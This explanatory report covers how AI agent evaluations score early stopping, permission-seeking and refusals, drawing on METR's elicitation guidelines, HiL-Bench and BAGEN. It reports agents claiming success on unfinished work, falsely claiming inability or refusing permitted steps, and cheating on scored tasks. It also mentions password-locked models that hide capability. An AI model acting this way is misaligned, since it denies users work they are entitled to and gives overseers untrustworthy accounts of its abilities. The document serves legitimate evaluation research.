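# Task abandonment and permission-seeking in evaluations of AI agents

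## How an agent is tested and the ways a run ends early

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a command line, sees the result and decides what to do next. AI companies, government institutes and independent testing groups give agents long tasks to estimate what they can do, particularly how much work they can complete on their own and how well they can attack computer systems. Some attempts end early because the agent declares the task impossible with most of its allowance unused, reports success on unfinished work, asks for an approval that nobody is there to give, or refuses a step. The testers then have to decide whether to end the attempt or send the agent back to work, and how to score what it did, and these decisions change the published estimates.

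*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) converted more than 80 test suites to a common format that defines a task by its instruction, its environment (the computer the agent works on), its tests and a reference solution. The scaffold is the set of prompts, tools, memory handling and stopping rules around the model. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, calls it a harness. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, and the transcript is the full log of the run.

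Many cyber tests use capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), security exercises in which the player has to find a hidden string, the flag. Grading is easy because the player's answer either matches the flag or does not. *Capture the Flags* (2026) reproduces a simple example from the widely used Cybench suite. The player gets an encrypted message and the code that encrypted it, and has to work out how to reverse the encryption. In an invented task of the same kind, called Scrambled Note, a folder on a Linux machine holds a short script and the garbled text it produced from a message. The original message contains a string of the form flag{...}.

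### One run, step by step

The UK AI Security Institute, AISI for short, has described the simple loop that it ran on its own private CTFs. A run opens with a system message, which sets out the agent's situation. AISI keeps the exact wording to itself, but says that the message is 144 words long, tells the agent to work without user input, describes the tools, and asks for tenacity along with rigour and creativity. Next comes a user message with the task. For Scrambled Note it would give the location of the folder and the format of the flag, and perhaps nothing more. (One of AISI's sample prompts consists of a single cryptic hint and the flag format.)

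The model replies with a message that can contain hidden reasoning, visible commentary, and a tool call. On Scrambled Note, the model might write that it will read the script first, and its tool call might be a command that prints the file. The scaffold runs the command in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine, and adds the output to the conversation. It then sends the conversation back to the model without the hidden reasoning, and the model writes its next message. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) counts each model response as one turn.

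A few turns later, the agent has understood the script, written a program that reverses it, and read the flag in the program's output. It submits the flag using the submission tool. A grading program compares it with the correct flag, and the run ends with a pass.

A run may never get that far, so the evaluator sets a budget. *Custom Agents*, a page in the documentation for AISI's open-source testing framework Inspect, lists limits on tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), messages, clock time, and working time, which excludes waits for shared resources. Other evaluators limit turns, tool calls or money. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens in its CTF runs. A run also ended when the agent submitted the correct flag or when the conversation outgrew the context window, the most text the model can take in at once. A full context window need not end a run if the scaffold has compaction,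 which replaces the long history with a summary so that the agent can continue with its remaining budget.

### When a message contains no tool call

Sometimes the model writes a message and calls no tool. Kang and colleagues call this a stop response and note that whether it ends the run depends on the execution policy, a rule the evaluator wrote.

In AISI's loop, a message without a tool call does not end the run. The scaffold automatically inserts a message encouraging the agent to continue using its own judgement. The ready-made agent in Inspect, described in AISI's *ReAct Agent*, does the same by default, and its message also tells the agent to call the submission tool if it believes it has finished. The loops continue because models sometimes write that they are about to call a tool and then fail to call it, and stopping there would turn that slip into a failed attempt.

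The minimal loop in AISI's guide to custom agents executes any tool call in the model's message and stops if there is none. The first message without a tool call therefore ends the run, however much budget remains. AISI's ready-made agent also stops this way by default if the evaluator switches off its submission tool.

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) end a run after 80 steps or after three text-only replies in a row. Their agents can also end it by calling a completion tool or, in one version of the test, a tool that hands the problem to a human. Rodionov uses a small script that resumes the same conversation whenever the agent returns control, reminding it of the goal but giving no advice about the task.

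Scaffolds with the same name can follow different rules for ending a run. "ReAct" usually refers to the loop of reasoning, tool call and result. AISI's ReAct agent continues after a stop response, while the scaffold that Kang and colleagues call ReAct ends the run at that point. A results table that lists only "a ReAct agent" therefore does not show how the failed runs ended.

### Five behaviours on the same task

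Suppose that five agents attempt Scrambled Note and that each has used about a twentieth of its budget when the trouble starts.

Task abandonment means ending or ceasing to work on an unfinished task while budget remains. After nine commands the first agent writes that the script destroys information, so nobody could recover the message, and it calls no further tool. (It is wrong. The script is reversible.)

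An agent makes a premature success claim when it submits its work or reports the task finished without having met the requirements. The second agent decodes half of the flag, guesses the rest and submits the result. It could have checked its answer with one command that scrambled it and compared the output with the file.

Permission-seeking is pausing to ask for confirmation, approval or information before acting. For example, the third agent works out how to reverse the script, then asks whether it may save a new file in the folder.

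In a hard refusal, the model explicitly says that it will not do the task or one of its steps. The fourth agent, for example, reads the task and replies that it cannot help recover a message that someone else encrypted.

In a soft refusal, the agent stops engaging with the task without saying that it refuses. The fifth agent clearly explains what the script does, but then advises the user to write a program that reverses it instead of using Python to write one itself.

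These categories overlap. A soft refusal with budget left over is also an abandonment, and AISI counts claims that the task is impossible as soft refusals, so the first and fifth agents would fall into the same class. The terms imply different causes, but the cause is often unclear from the transcript. An agent that gives the user instructions may be avoiding the task, or it may have lapsed into acting like a chat assistant whose user carries out the steps.

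What the transcript does show is the form of the last messages, and that depends on the stopping rule too.

| Behaviour | Trace in the log | If a stop response ends the run | If the scaffold sends a continuation message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task abandonment | Tool calls, then a verdict that the task is impossible | Run over, budget mostly unspent | The agent tries something new, or repeats its verdict until the budget is gone |
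| Premature success claim | A wrong submission, or a text announcing success with no submission | Run over after the text | The agent gets another chance to submit; after a wrong submission, the number of allowed attempts decides |
| Permission-seeking | A question to the user | Run over with the question open | An automatic message arrives where an answer would, and the agent may take it for a yes |
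| Hard refusal | A statement that the model will not do it, sometimes before any tool call | Run over | The agent repeats the refusal or starts work |
| Soft refusal | Long commentary, no tool calls | Run over | More commentary, or a return to work |

A message that tells the agent to proceed on its own judgement is meant for cases where the agent forgot to call a tool. But an agent that has just asked for permission reads it as consent, even though no person considered the request.

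The number of allowed submissions matters in a similar way. AISI's ready-made agent gets one attempt by default, so the second agent's guess would end its run. In the CTF runs that AISI described, agents could submit as often as they liked, so the same guess would have used only a few tokens.

The score does not record these differences. If none of the five agents goes on to find the flag, all five fail, and so does a sixth that spent its entire budget on wrong ideas about the script. Chen and colleagues point out that quitting after a single error earns the same mark as working until the budget runs out, although one agent stopped too early and the other too late. Repeating the runs only partly helps. AISI's usual statistic, pass@k, is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A task still counts as solved if one run in ten ends early and another succeeds, but if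 the agent asks for permission at the same step every time, all ten runs fail. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* notes that pass rates show how often agents fail but not why.

### Tests in which nobody answers

In most tests, nobody reads an agent's question until the run is over, whereas a person using a coding assistant can type a yes and lose perhaps ten seconds. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, builds its tasks to be self-contained, and none of them involves several rounds of interaction with a human (METR, 2026). The disposition that suits a developer's main product may therefore differ from the one that does well on a test, and METR (2024) lists this difference among the causes of misleading failures.

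Evaluators could have a person respond to the agent during a run. Inspect has an optional tool that lets the model ask the user questions, according to AISI's *Standard Tools*. AISI's *Agent Intervention* explains how an operator can attach to a running agent and type messages to it if the evaluator has enabled the feature, and the transcript records each intervention. But someone would have to be available during the runs, and one METR evaluation of a single model involves about 1,000 of them. The answers would also vary with the person giving them, which would make models harder to compare. In the test by Chen and colleagues, the agent can call a tool to hand a problem to a human, but this only files a ticket and ends the run, so the agent gets no reply.

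Unanswered questions can affect one of the most cited numbers in the field, the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the time humans typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR estimates it from a curve of success against task length. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long it works alone, and agents usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do. METR runs the agent six times on each task, up to a limit on tokens and time. If an agent stops to ask a question on a task that takes an expert four hours, and the run ends there, it counts as a failure on a four-hour task unless METR's staff have caught and fixed the problem.

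### What a failed run can mean

A failure on Scrambled Note has at least three possible explanations. The agent may be unable to do the task. It may not have tried, or may have given up. Or the scaffold may have ended an attempt that was still making progress.

The sixth agent used up its budget on wrong ideas, which is decent evidence that it couldn't do the task, at least within that budget. The fourth agent refused at the outset, so its run provides almost no evidence about whether it could have reversed the script. A clear example of the third explanation is an agent that writes the correct program, announces that it will now run it, and forgets to attach the tool call. The minimal loop ends the run there, even though the agent needed only one more command to get the flag.

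Other cases are harder to classify. The first agent stopped trying because it misread the script. A more capable agent would have seen that the scrambling was reversible, so the early exit is partly a failure of skill. If a mistake in the task's setup had left the garbled text out of the folder, the agent would have been right to call the task impossible, and an agent that kept trying for two million tokens would have shown worse judgement for the same score. Running the task again with a continuation message can show whether the agent could have done more, but the second result then reflects both the agent and the prompting.

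Evaluators disagree about what to do with such runs. METR recommended in its guidelines that evaluators correct easily fixable failures, such as refusals and waiting for approval, before scoring, because the test should measure what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work on it. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a coding agent is useful only if it can recognise when it has tried enough, so tests should also score stopping and asking for help.

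## The view that early stopping and refusal should be corrected before scoring

METR's recommendation follows from the purpose of a safety evaluation. A company deciding whether it can safely store, release or scale up a model needs to know what the model could do for somebody who wants to cause harm, and that person can try to change the model's behavior. Someone who steals the model can say yes when it stops to ask for permission, and anyone who has its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can try to train away its refusals. Behavior that a little prompting or training can remove offers almost no protection, so on this view it should not lower the score.

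METR's example protocol for testing dangerous autonomy covers harm that a model could carry out from start to finish without depending on people. The model need not escape or form harmful goals, because a person could steal its weights and then prompt or fine-tune it (train it a little further) to cause the harm. METR's (2024) guidelines on elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's best performance, give two more reasons to do this work. Once a company deploys a model widely, many users may try out prompts and tools, and an evaluator can hardly set an upper limit on what the most skilled of them will achieve. A developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of its ability, and active elicitation makes this harder to do successfully.

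The protocol's scoring rule shows how much early stopping could matter. METR sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a human, with tasks at each level taking about four times as long as those at the level before. The evaluator adds up the success rates on the seven levels to get L, and the agent's horizon is 4^L minutes. One of METR's illustrative agents succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the first five levels and on none at the last two. Its L is 3.34, so its horizon is about 1.7 hours.

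Suppose the same agent stops to ask for permission in a quarter of the runs it would have completed, and the scaffold ends those runs. L falls to about 2.5 and the horizon to 32 minutes. METR suggested, as a very conservative bound, that a model scoring below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe. Stopping to ask would move this agent from above that bound to below it, even though a one-word answer would have let it finish those runs.

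Under METR's protocol, elicitation is adequate if another team could not rapidly and predictably improve the score. METR concedes in the guidelines that if another team tried 100 strategies, one of them might produce a large gain within a week. Evaluators only have to vouch that they know of no approach that would predictably produce such a gain.

METR's treatment of its human testers also suggests an argument from fairness to the agent. METR leaves people's failed attempts out of its estimates of how long tasks take, because they often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. An agent that fails because it waited for a reply would seem to deserve the same allowance. The parallel is loose, since leaving out a human failure changes the estimated length of a task, while excusing an agent's failure changes its success rate. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026)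 makes the related criticism that low benchmark scores sometimes reflect incidental failures rather than gaps in capability.

### Refusals in the 2023 study of autonomous tasks

METR was already correcting refusals before it wrote the guidelines. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) tested four agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude on 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a file system, and one of the hardest was to obtain a student's login details by phishing. (The student had consented, and the researchers intercepted the emails.) The researchers wanted to test whether the agents could do the tasks, not whether they were inclined to.

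They distinguished ethical refusals, in which the model declines for moral or legal reasons, from ability refusals, in which it falsely claims that it can't do that kind of action. For example, one agent found a suitable service for making a phone call, then wrote that as a language model it could not create an account. After either kind of refusal, a human overseer edited the reply and let the model continue. The edits added no information about the task. They were meant to show what a model not trained to refuse might do, and to give some small indication of what malicious actors could achieve by fine-tuning.

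In the phishing run that the paper describes in detail, the overseers overrode ten refusals, about 6% of the agent's actions, but the agent still failed. It researched a different person with the same name, built an unconvincing copy of the login page, and got stuck in a loop while signing up for web hosting. This is useful evidence for the view, because the researchers would have seen none of these errors if the run had ended at the first refusal. Overriding the refusals did not inflate the result, and it gave the researchers better grounds for scoring the run as a failure.

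Kinniment and colleagues did not give the same help to agents that gave up. They ended a run when the agent concluded that it couldn't do the task or otherwise abandoned it. One agent stopped looking for the phone service's credentials after a single guess, and another abandoned a model-training task after setbacks. A third gave advice instead of writing the program it was supposed to write, then got stuck in a loop. All three counted as failures. By March 2024, METR was recommending that evaluators correct much of this behaviour too.

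### Three classes of failure and their remedies

The guidelines start with basic elicitation, in which the evaluator fine-tunes the model to follow instructions and use tools, and gives it the best scaffold available. The evaluator then uses a development set of tasks to find and fix problems, and a separate test set to produce the score. After each round of runs, the evaluator reads the failures and sorts them into three classes.

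| Class | What METR means by it | Examples | What to do on the test set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spurious failure | Unrelated to the underlying capability, cheap to fix, and the same fix works on almost any task | An ethical refusal; submitting an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left; a bug that cuts off the instructions | Fix the cause and rerun the task, patch the run and let it continue, or count it as a success |
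| Real failure | No obvious fix, and it is unclear whether the model could easily learn the skill | Wrong reasoning about a tricky technical concept; trouble using information from earlier in the run | Leave it as a failure, after an honest attempt to reduce such failures on the development set |
| Tradeoff | An easy fix for this task that may cause trouble on others | Checking each step so carefully that the budget runs out | Either treat it as spurious, or work on it on the development set and leave whatever remains |

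The evaluator works on the development set until they have dealt with every spurious failure and all other major types of failure, or may stop once they have addressed the five most important causes and new types are taking their place. Keeping the test set separate guards against fixes that help only on the development tasks. If the agent scores much better on the development set than on the test set, the evaluator may have overfitted the scaffold to the development tasks.

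METR's guidelines deliberately make it easier to raise a score than to lower one. If excluding or repeating runs significantly lowers the total, METR treats this as evidence that somebody is gaming the test. An agent can also succeed spuriously, for example because a bug makes the grader accept a wrong answer. METR worries that a developer could lower a dangerous model's score by calling its successes spurious, so it recommends altering and rerunning such a task only if the code has a clear bug or a new human attempt shows that the task is easier than its rating.

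### The behaviours METR calls spurious

METR's list of spurious failures covers most of the behaviour of the five agents on Scrambled Note. It includes ethical refusals, false claims of inability, and "laziness", by which METR means doing part of a task and suggesting that someone else finish it, or only describing what the work would involve. It also includes waiting for confirmation, approval or more information, and trying to ask a human for clarification when the agent has no means of doing so. The other failures are giving up with plenty of the token budget left, attempting only an easier version of the task, and taking a task's difficulty as a sign that the instructions contain a mistake.

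METR gives three tests for failures that come from a model's disposition. First, an attentive person who can follow complex instructions, but has no expertise in the subject or special knowledge of the task, should be able to spot and correct the failure. Second, GPT-4 should be trainable to recognise examples with high accuracy. Third, the failure should recur, mostly in the same direction. Always underestimating the difficulty of tasks meets this third test, but underestimating some and overestimating others does not.

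The first test limits how much hidden help a correction can give the agent. If someone who knows nothing about cryptography can correct the run, the correction probably didn't help the agent with the cryptography.

### One run through the procedure

The third agent on Scrambled Note had a plan for reversing the script but stopped to ask whether it could save a file. Suppose the scaffold ended the run there and the grader recorded a failure.

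A reviewer reads the transcript and writes down why the run failed. The agent asked a question that nobody was going to answer, which is easy to see, and a model could learn to flag such questions. The reviewer then looks at other runs and finds that the agent also asks before writing files on several unrelated tasks. The failure is spurious, because one sentence in the system message saying that the agent may write files and that no user is present would probably help on all of them.

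METR allows three remedies, and they can lead to different scores. Suppose the agent's plan for reversing the script contains a small error. If the evaluator adds the sentence and reruns the task, the agent starts over and might make a different mistake. If the evaluator restores the run to the moment of the question and lets it continue, the agent has most of its budget left to find the error, though it may not. If the evaluator counts the run as a success, the error goes undetected. That last remedy is reasonable when the agent already had the flag and only failed to submit it, but here it would credit the agent with a program it hadn't written.

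The first agent, which gave up because it misread the script, is harder to classify. METR lists giving up with budget left as a spurious failure, but gives wrong reasoning about a technical concept as an example of a real one, and this agent did both. A reviewer without expertise would notice that it stopped early but not that its verdict was wrong. The classification depends on which mistake the reviewer considers decisive.

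### Giving up on a task and giving up on an approach

METR's list has a similar difficulty. It classes giving up on a task with budget left as spurious, but giving up too easily on a particular approach as a tradeoff. It lists the opposite fault, pursuing an unpromising strategy for too long, next to that tradeoff. This makes sense because telling an agent to persist may fix the first fault but worsen the second. But when a task has only one sensible approach, giving up on that approach also means giving up on the task. The guidelines let evaluators either patch tradeoffs during the test or leave them as failures, so two careful teams could follow the guidelines on the same transcripts and report different scores.

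METR acknowledged that it had little evidence for the scheme. It described the recommendations as somewhat informed guesses, based on its experience of which failures seemed fixable. It had not yet run a full evaluation this way, or shown by experiment that the three classes were natural groups or responded to fixes as it expected. In *Resources*, the overview it published with the guidelines, METR warned that the procedure overestimates capability if evaluators wrongly treat failures as spurious. The procedure can also underestimate capability if evaluators mistake spurious failures for real ones, or if a fixable limitation never shows up as a distinct failure that they could correct. Detecting and correcting failures during the test also takes a lot of labour.

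METR proposed checking the whole procedure with a password-locked model, which a developer trains to act less capable than it is unless the prompt contains a certain password. If the procedure measures capability and not disposition, it should give the same score with and without the password. METR called this check an ideal and did not require it.

### What happened when METR corrected GPT-4o's runs

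METR produced some evidence by applying the scheme to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It ran an agent with a simple scaffold ten times on each of 77 tasks. Trained annotators then identified the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. METR classified 78 of these mistakes (51%) as spurious, 68 (45%) as real and 6 (4%) as tradeoffs.

Early stopping accounted for a fairly small part of this. The annotators found 18 early returns (12%), in which the agent submitted an answer before it had enough information to know it was done and long before it ran out of tokens. In one run, the agent had to find the word behind a cryptographic hash, a scrambled form that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. It wrote a program to search for the word and then submitted "fence", apparently at random. Bad reasoning was much more common, at 28%, and neither refusals nor requests for approval were among the five most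 common types.

METR also tested whether correcting a mistake would make failed runs succeed. It took ten failed runs in which the agent had suddenly jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning didn't support. This mistake seemed easy to catch, since GPT-4-Turbo, a weaker model, caught all 20 examples of it that METR provided. METR rewound each run to the jump, had the agent generate several possible next actions, and continued from the first one that didn't repeat the mistake, doing the same whenever the mistake recurred. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. Three of the other six failed because the agent got stuck repeating the same action until its tokens ran out.

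METR took this as evidence that a meaningful share of the failures was fixable, which seems right. But the most generous remedy, counting all ten runs as successes, would have been wrong about six of them, which gives a rough estimate of its risk.

If an agent fails 60% of its runs and about half of those failures are spurious, as GPT-4o's were, counting every spurious failure as a success raises its success rate from 40% to about 71%. If correction turns only four in ten of the spurious failures into successes, the rate rises to about 52%. The real figure for GPT-4o could be higher or lower than either calculation implies, because the sample was only ten runs and METR chose a kind of mistake that was easy to patch. Some of the four corrected runs that succeeded might also have succeeded if rerun without correction, since agents' results vary a good deal between attempts. Kang and colleagues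 and Rodionov have since tested newer agents by sending them back to work after they stop.

### The o1 models

If half of an agent's failures might be fixable, its raw score is only a lower bound on what it can do. An evaluator who has to say what the model can't do needs an upper bound. METR ran into this problem in September 2024, when it tested o1-mini and o1-preview, OpenAI's first models trained to reason at length before answering. METR found that they did no better than the best public model it had already evaluated, but it could not confidently put an upper bound on their capabilities.

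METR also tested a version of the full o1 model on 50 families of autonomy tasks and a separate set of machine-learning research tasks. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) reports that METR expected its results to be underestimates, because the agents had limited computing time and its staff had limited time to improve the scaffolds. The paper adds that METR had far fewer resources for this test than its own example protocol called for.

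The view has a practical weakness. Its supporters want to know what a model could do after modest further work, but to find out, someone has to do a good part of that work. METR intended its procedure as a shortcut that a small team could finish in about a month, but evaluators often have less time than that.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

For its June 2025 report on DeepSeek and Qwen models, METR spent roughly one working day on elicitation for each model, and it cautioned that other scaffolds might get much better performance from them. In November 2025, METR had about two weeks to test OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Eight days in, it learned that a bug might have affected the version it was testing and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later.

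That report uses the term "spurious failure" for something narrower than refusals and early stops. METR read many failed runs by an earlier version of the model and found that some tasks were broken, because they were ambiguous or assumed abilities that the scaffold didn't provide. Leaving out seven problem tasks raised the 50% time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this procedure "highly biased" because it had looked only at failures, where a reviewer can find reasons to raise a score but not to lower it. Leaving out the same tasks also raised the estimate for the earlier GPT-5 by about 28%, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed.

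Evaluators also need to read successful runs, because some agents cheat. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reported that in METR's June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

METR now corrects spurious failures mainly before the scored runs begin. As METR describes its 2026 practice, staff first try a new model on a small development set, choose a scaffold, and adjust for any spurious failures they see. They then start the scored runs on the test set. They restart runs when the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing, and they check whether the agent had enough tokens. The description doesn't include a step for reviewers to correct individual runs in which the agent asked a question or gave up, though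 the 2024 guidelines would have allowed such corrections.

Unlike patching individual runs, this treats every run the same way and doesn't require guessing how an abandoned attempt would have ended. But it only works for habits that show up on the development set. If an agent starts asking for approval only on the long tasks in the test set, those runs count as failures unless METR notices the pattern and reruns the tasks.

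An outside evaluator also relies on the developer to say which fixes exist. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI told METR that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically, and that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities. METR relied on these statements without verifying them independently.

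## The view that stopping and asking are judgements that belong in the score

METR wants to know what a model could do for someone who puts some effort into getting it to work. A company choosing a coding agent wants to know how the product will behave with the prompt, tools and stopping rule that come with it. If the third agent on Scrambled Note stops to ask whether it may save a file, METR's reviewer can reasonably fix the problem and rerun the task. The company's staff will get that question every time, and whether they like it or find it annoying, it is part of the product the company is buying.

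People who want to score these behaviours are mostly trying to answer the company's question. They argue that knowing when to carry on is part of the skill of doing long tasks, so a scaffold that keeps sending the agent back does some of the agent's work. They also argue that asking or quitting is often correct, and that ordinary tests give the same mark to an agent that guessed a missing requirement as to one that checked.

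### Deciding how long to keep going

In *UltraHorizon*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested five models in three simulated worlds whose rules the agent has to discover. In Mystery Grid, for example, the agent moves around a 10-by-10 grid on which five letters change its score or energy in hidden ways. It can submit its answer only once, when it thinks it has worked out the rules. Some models submitted too early and others too late, and the researchers thought this might make the comparison unfair. They therefore used two settings, one where the agent chose when to submit and one where it had a fixed number of steps (50 in two of the worlds and 25 in the third, a genetics laboratory).

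The agents behaved very differently when they could choose when to stop. In Sequence Exploration, where they had to infer how the environment transforms strings of letters, the models averaged between 54 and 99 tool calls when the number of steps was fixed and 18 to 25 when they could stop freely. Qwen3-235B scored 6.44 points lower on this task when it was free to stop. But in the genetics laboratory, DeepSeek-V3 cut its calls from 71 to 12 when free to stop and did slightly better.

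Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about 4 points in both Mystery Grid and the genetics laboratory when it could decide for itself when to stop. Luo and colleagues suggest that the fixed number of steps was too small for it. Their counts don't fit this explanation very well, because Gemini made fewer calls when it had the choice, 72 instead of 79 in Mystery Grid and 33 instead of 69 in the laboratory. Perhaps it did better because it submitted before its history became cluttered.

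Higher step limits didn't reliably help either. Luo and colleagues ran another model, GLM-4.5, 32 times at each of several step limits. Its score in Mystery Grid peaked at 7.3 out of 100 with 125 steps and fell to 6.6 with 150, and in the genetics laboratory it did best with the lowest limit. These are 2025 models, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents. But a score obtained with a fixed number of steps still partly reflects the evaluator's decision about how long the agent should work.

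Agents can also fail by persisting. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares command-line agents trained with different horizon lengths. The 16K version, which had the longest horizon, recovered best when something went wrong, but it did worse on some tasks that a shorter-horizon version could already solve. On a task using the text editor Vim, the 8K version succeeded in five of eight attempts, while the 16K version succeeded in three and had much longer runs. That difference could easily be chance, but failed runs on another task show how it might arise. The agent often wrote a working script, noticed a small formatting problem, and broke the script while trying to fix it. METR would probably class this as a tradeoff.

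### Can agents tell when a task is hopeless?

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested this with five models on box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software bugs and a simulated warehouse. They logged each agent's run, then replayed the log to the same model and, at each turn, asked it either to estimate how much more budget it would need or to declare the task impossible. Because they asked after the run, the questions used none of the agent's budget and couldn't change what the agent did.

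The researchers then calculated what would have happened if each run had ended when the model first called the task impossible. This would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the more cautious models, would have stopped 62 of its 169 failed runs. GPT-5.2 Instant would have stopped 124 of 215, but in runs that went on to succeed, it wrongly called the task impossible at 6.6% of turns, compared with 2.2% for Opus.

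A customer who pays for tokens might accept losing some successes to save tokens, but an evaluator looking for the most that a model can do would not, because those successes are the results it is looking for.

The models' usual mistake in this test was to continue for too long. In runs that would fail, they still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and this rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Agents also quit too early. The first agent on Scrambled Note gave up with 95% of its budget left, and Kang and colleagues found that declaring an exploitation task impossible was associated with lower achievement.

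BAGEN supports the idea that this judgement is a separate skill. Across the models and environments, task success correlated only weakly (about 0.35) with the quality of the estimates. For example, Opus 4.7 fixed the most software bugs, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at predicting whether its own runs would succeed. Training can also improve the skill, at least on a narrow task. Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples from the box-pushing puzzles, and its accuracy at judging feasibility rose from 25.5% to about 90%. But training on one kind of task carried over poorly to another, and the trained models kept only 17–36% of their reward in the three transfers they tried.

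METR's side can reply that persistence is easy to add. Rodionov's script does little more than tell the agent to keep going, and someone who wants to misuse the model could write a similar one.

The reply is weaker when the agent lacks judgement. An evaluator can't use an automatic message to tell an agent that its approach is hopeless, or that its script already works and should be left alone. An attentive person without expertise often couldn't spot these problems either, so by METR's test the failure isn't spurious, even for an evaluator who cares only about capability. The first argument therefore bears on both questions. Persistence matters mainly for predicting how the product will behave, but judgement about when to stop also limits what a user could get from the model.

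### HiL-Bench: tasks that need a question

An evaluator needs tasks in which asking is the right move to test the second argument. METR's tasks are self-contained, so they don't work for this. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, built 300 suitable tasks for *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They started with 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks from existing benchmarks, choosing ones that top models could already do about 90% of the time. Annotators then removed or muddled pieces of information in each task, usually three to five. The researchers call each gap a blocker.

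Missing information accounts for about 42% of the blockers. For example, one database question is about the number of "quick pit stops" but doesn't define "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as one about the Middle East that doesn't specify which countries to include. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names schools in the south.

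Agents usually have to start work before they can see what is missing. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 63% of the blockers when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description and the tool for asking questions.

That tool is called ask_human, but the agent's questions go to a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, which compares each one with a list of the task's blockers. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the missing information. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". A question can resolve only one blocker, so asking for everything at once doesn't work. According to Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page, the system prompt tells the agent that a knowledgeable human is available and that it should ask when it can't find the information itself.

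Two checks support the claim that success depends on asking. The reference models had to pass a task no more than 5% of the time without the tool, which nearly rules out lucky guesses. At least one model had to pass about 90% of the time when given all the missing information.

### Scoring the questions

A pass rate alone wouldn't discourage an agent from asking about everything. Elfeki and colleagues therefore also measure precision, the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, and recall, the share of blockers that its questions resolve. They combine the two into a score called Ask-F1:

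Ask-F1 = (2 × precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has four blockers. The agent asks five questions, and three of them each resolve a different blocker. Its precision is 60% and its recall is 75%, so its Ask-F1 is about 67%. In an example from the paper, an agent resolves four of five blockers by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. The simple average of precision and recall would be 44%.

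The table shows the results that Elfeki and colleagues reported for four models. A model passes a task if it succeeds at least once in three attempts. (The software Ask-F1 scores are slightly lower than the formula gives for the averages in the same row, presumably because the researchers averaged over tasks.)

| Model | Passes with full information | Passes when it has to ask | Questions per task | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
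| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Database tasks** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 1.0 | 25% | 15% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 86% | 17% | 1.7 | 38% | 23% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 6.6 | 47% | 60% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 4.5 | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| **Software tasks** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 72% | 3% | 1.5 | 69% | 26% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 64% | 2% | 1.8 | 61% | 31% | 38% |
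| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 7% | 2.7 | 57% | 38% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 12% | 4.7 | 28% | 36% | 28% |

The GPT models asked few questions and mostly went ahead on wrong assumptions. Gemini asked the most on database tasks, but more than half of its questions were off target. Opus asked about equally often in both domains, and its questions were much better targeted on the database tasks. In database runs without the question tool, Opus sometimes recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway, which is close to a premature success claim. This happened in 9 of the 20 failures that the researchers classed as pursuing the wrong goal or inventing information. The count was still 8 of 20 when the tool was available, so the lack of anyone to tell probably doesn't explain the behaviour.

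Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the models lacked judgement, not ability. That seems mostly right, since the same models did well once they had the information. But the pass rate makes a moderate weakness in asking look much larger, because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. Suppose an agent finds each of four blockers 62% of the time, independently. It will find all four in about 15% of runs, and in at least one of three runs on about 38% of tasks. Opus's recall on database tasks was 62%, and it passed 38% of them, though the close match to this calculation is partly luck.

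Newer models have closed much of the gap. Claude Opus 4.7 led an earlier version of Scale's leaderboard with about 28%. By October 2026, Scale Labs listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at about 80% and GPT-6 Astra at about 65%. Two-thirds of the tasks are public, so some of these models may have trained on them.

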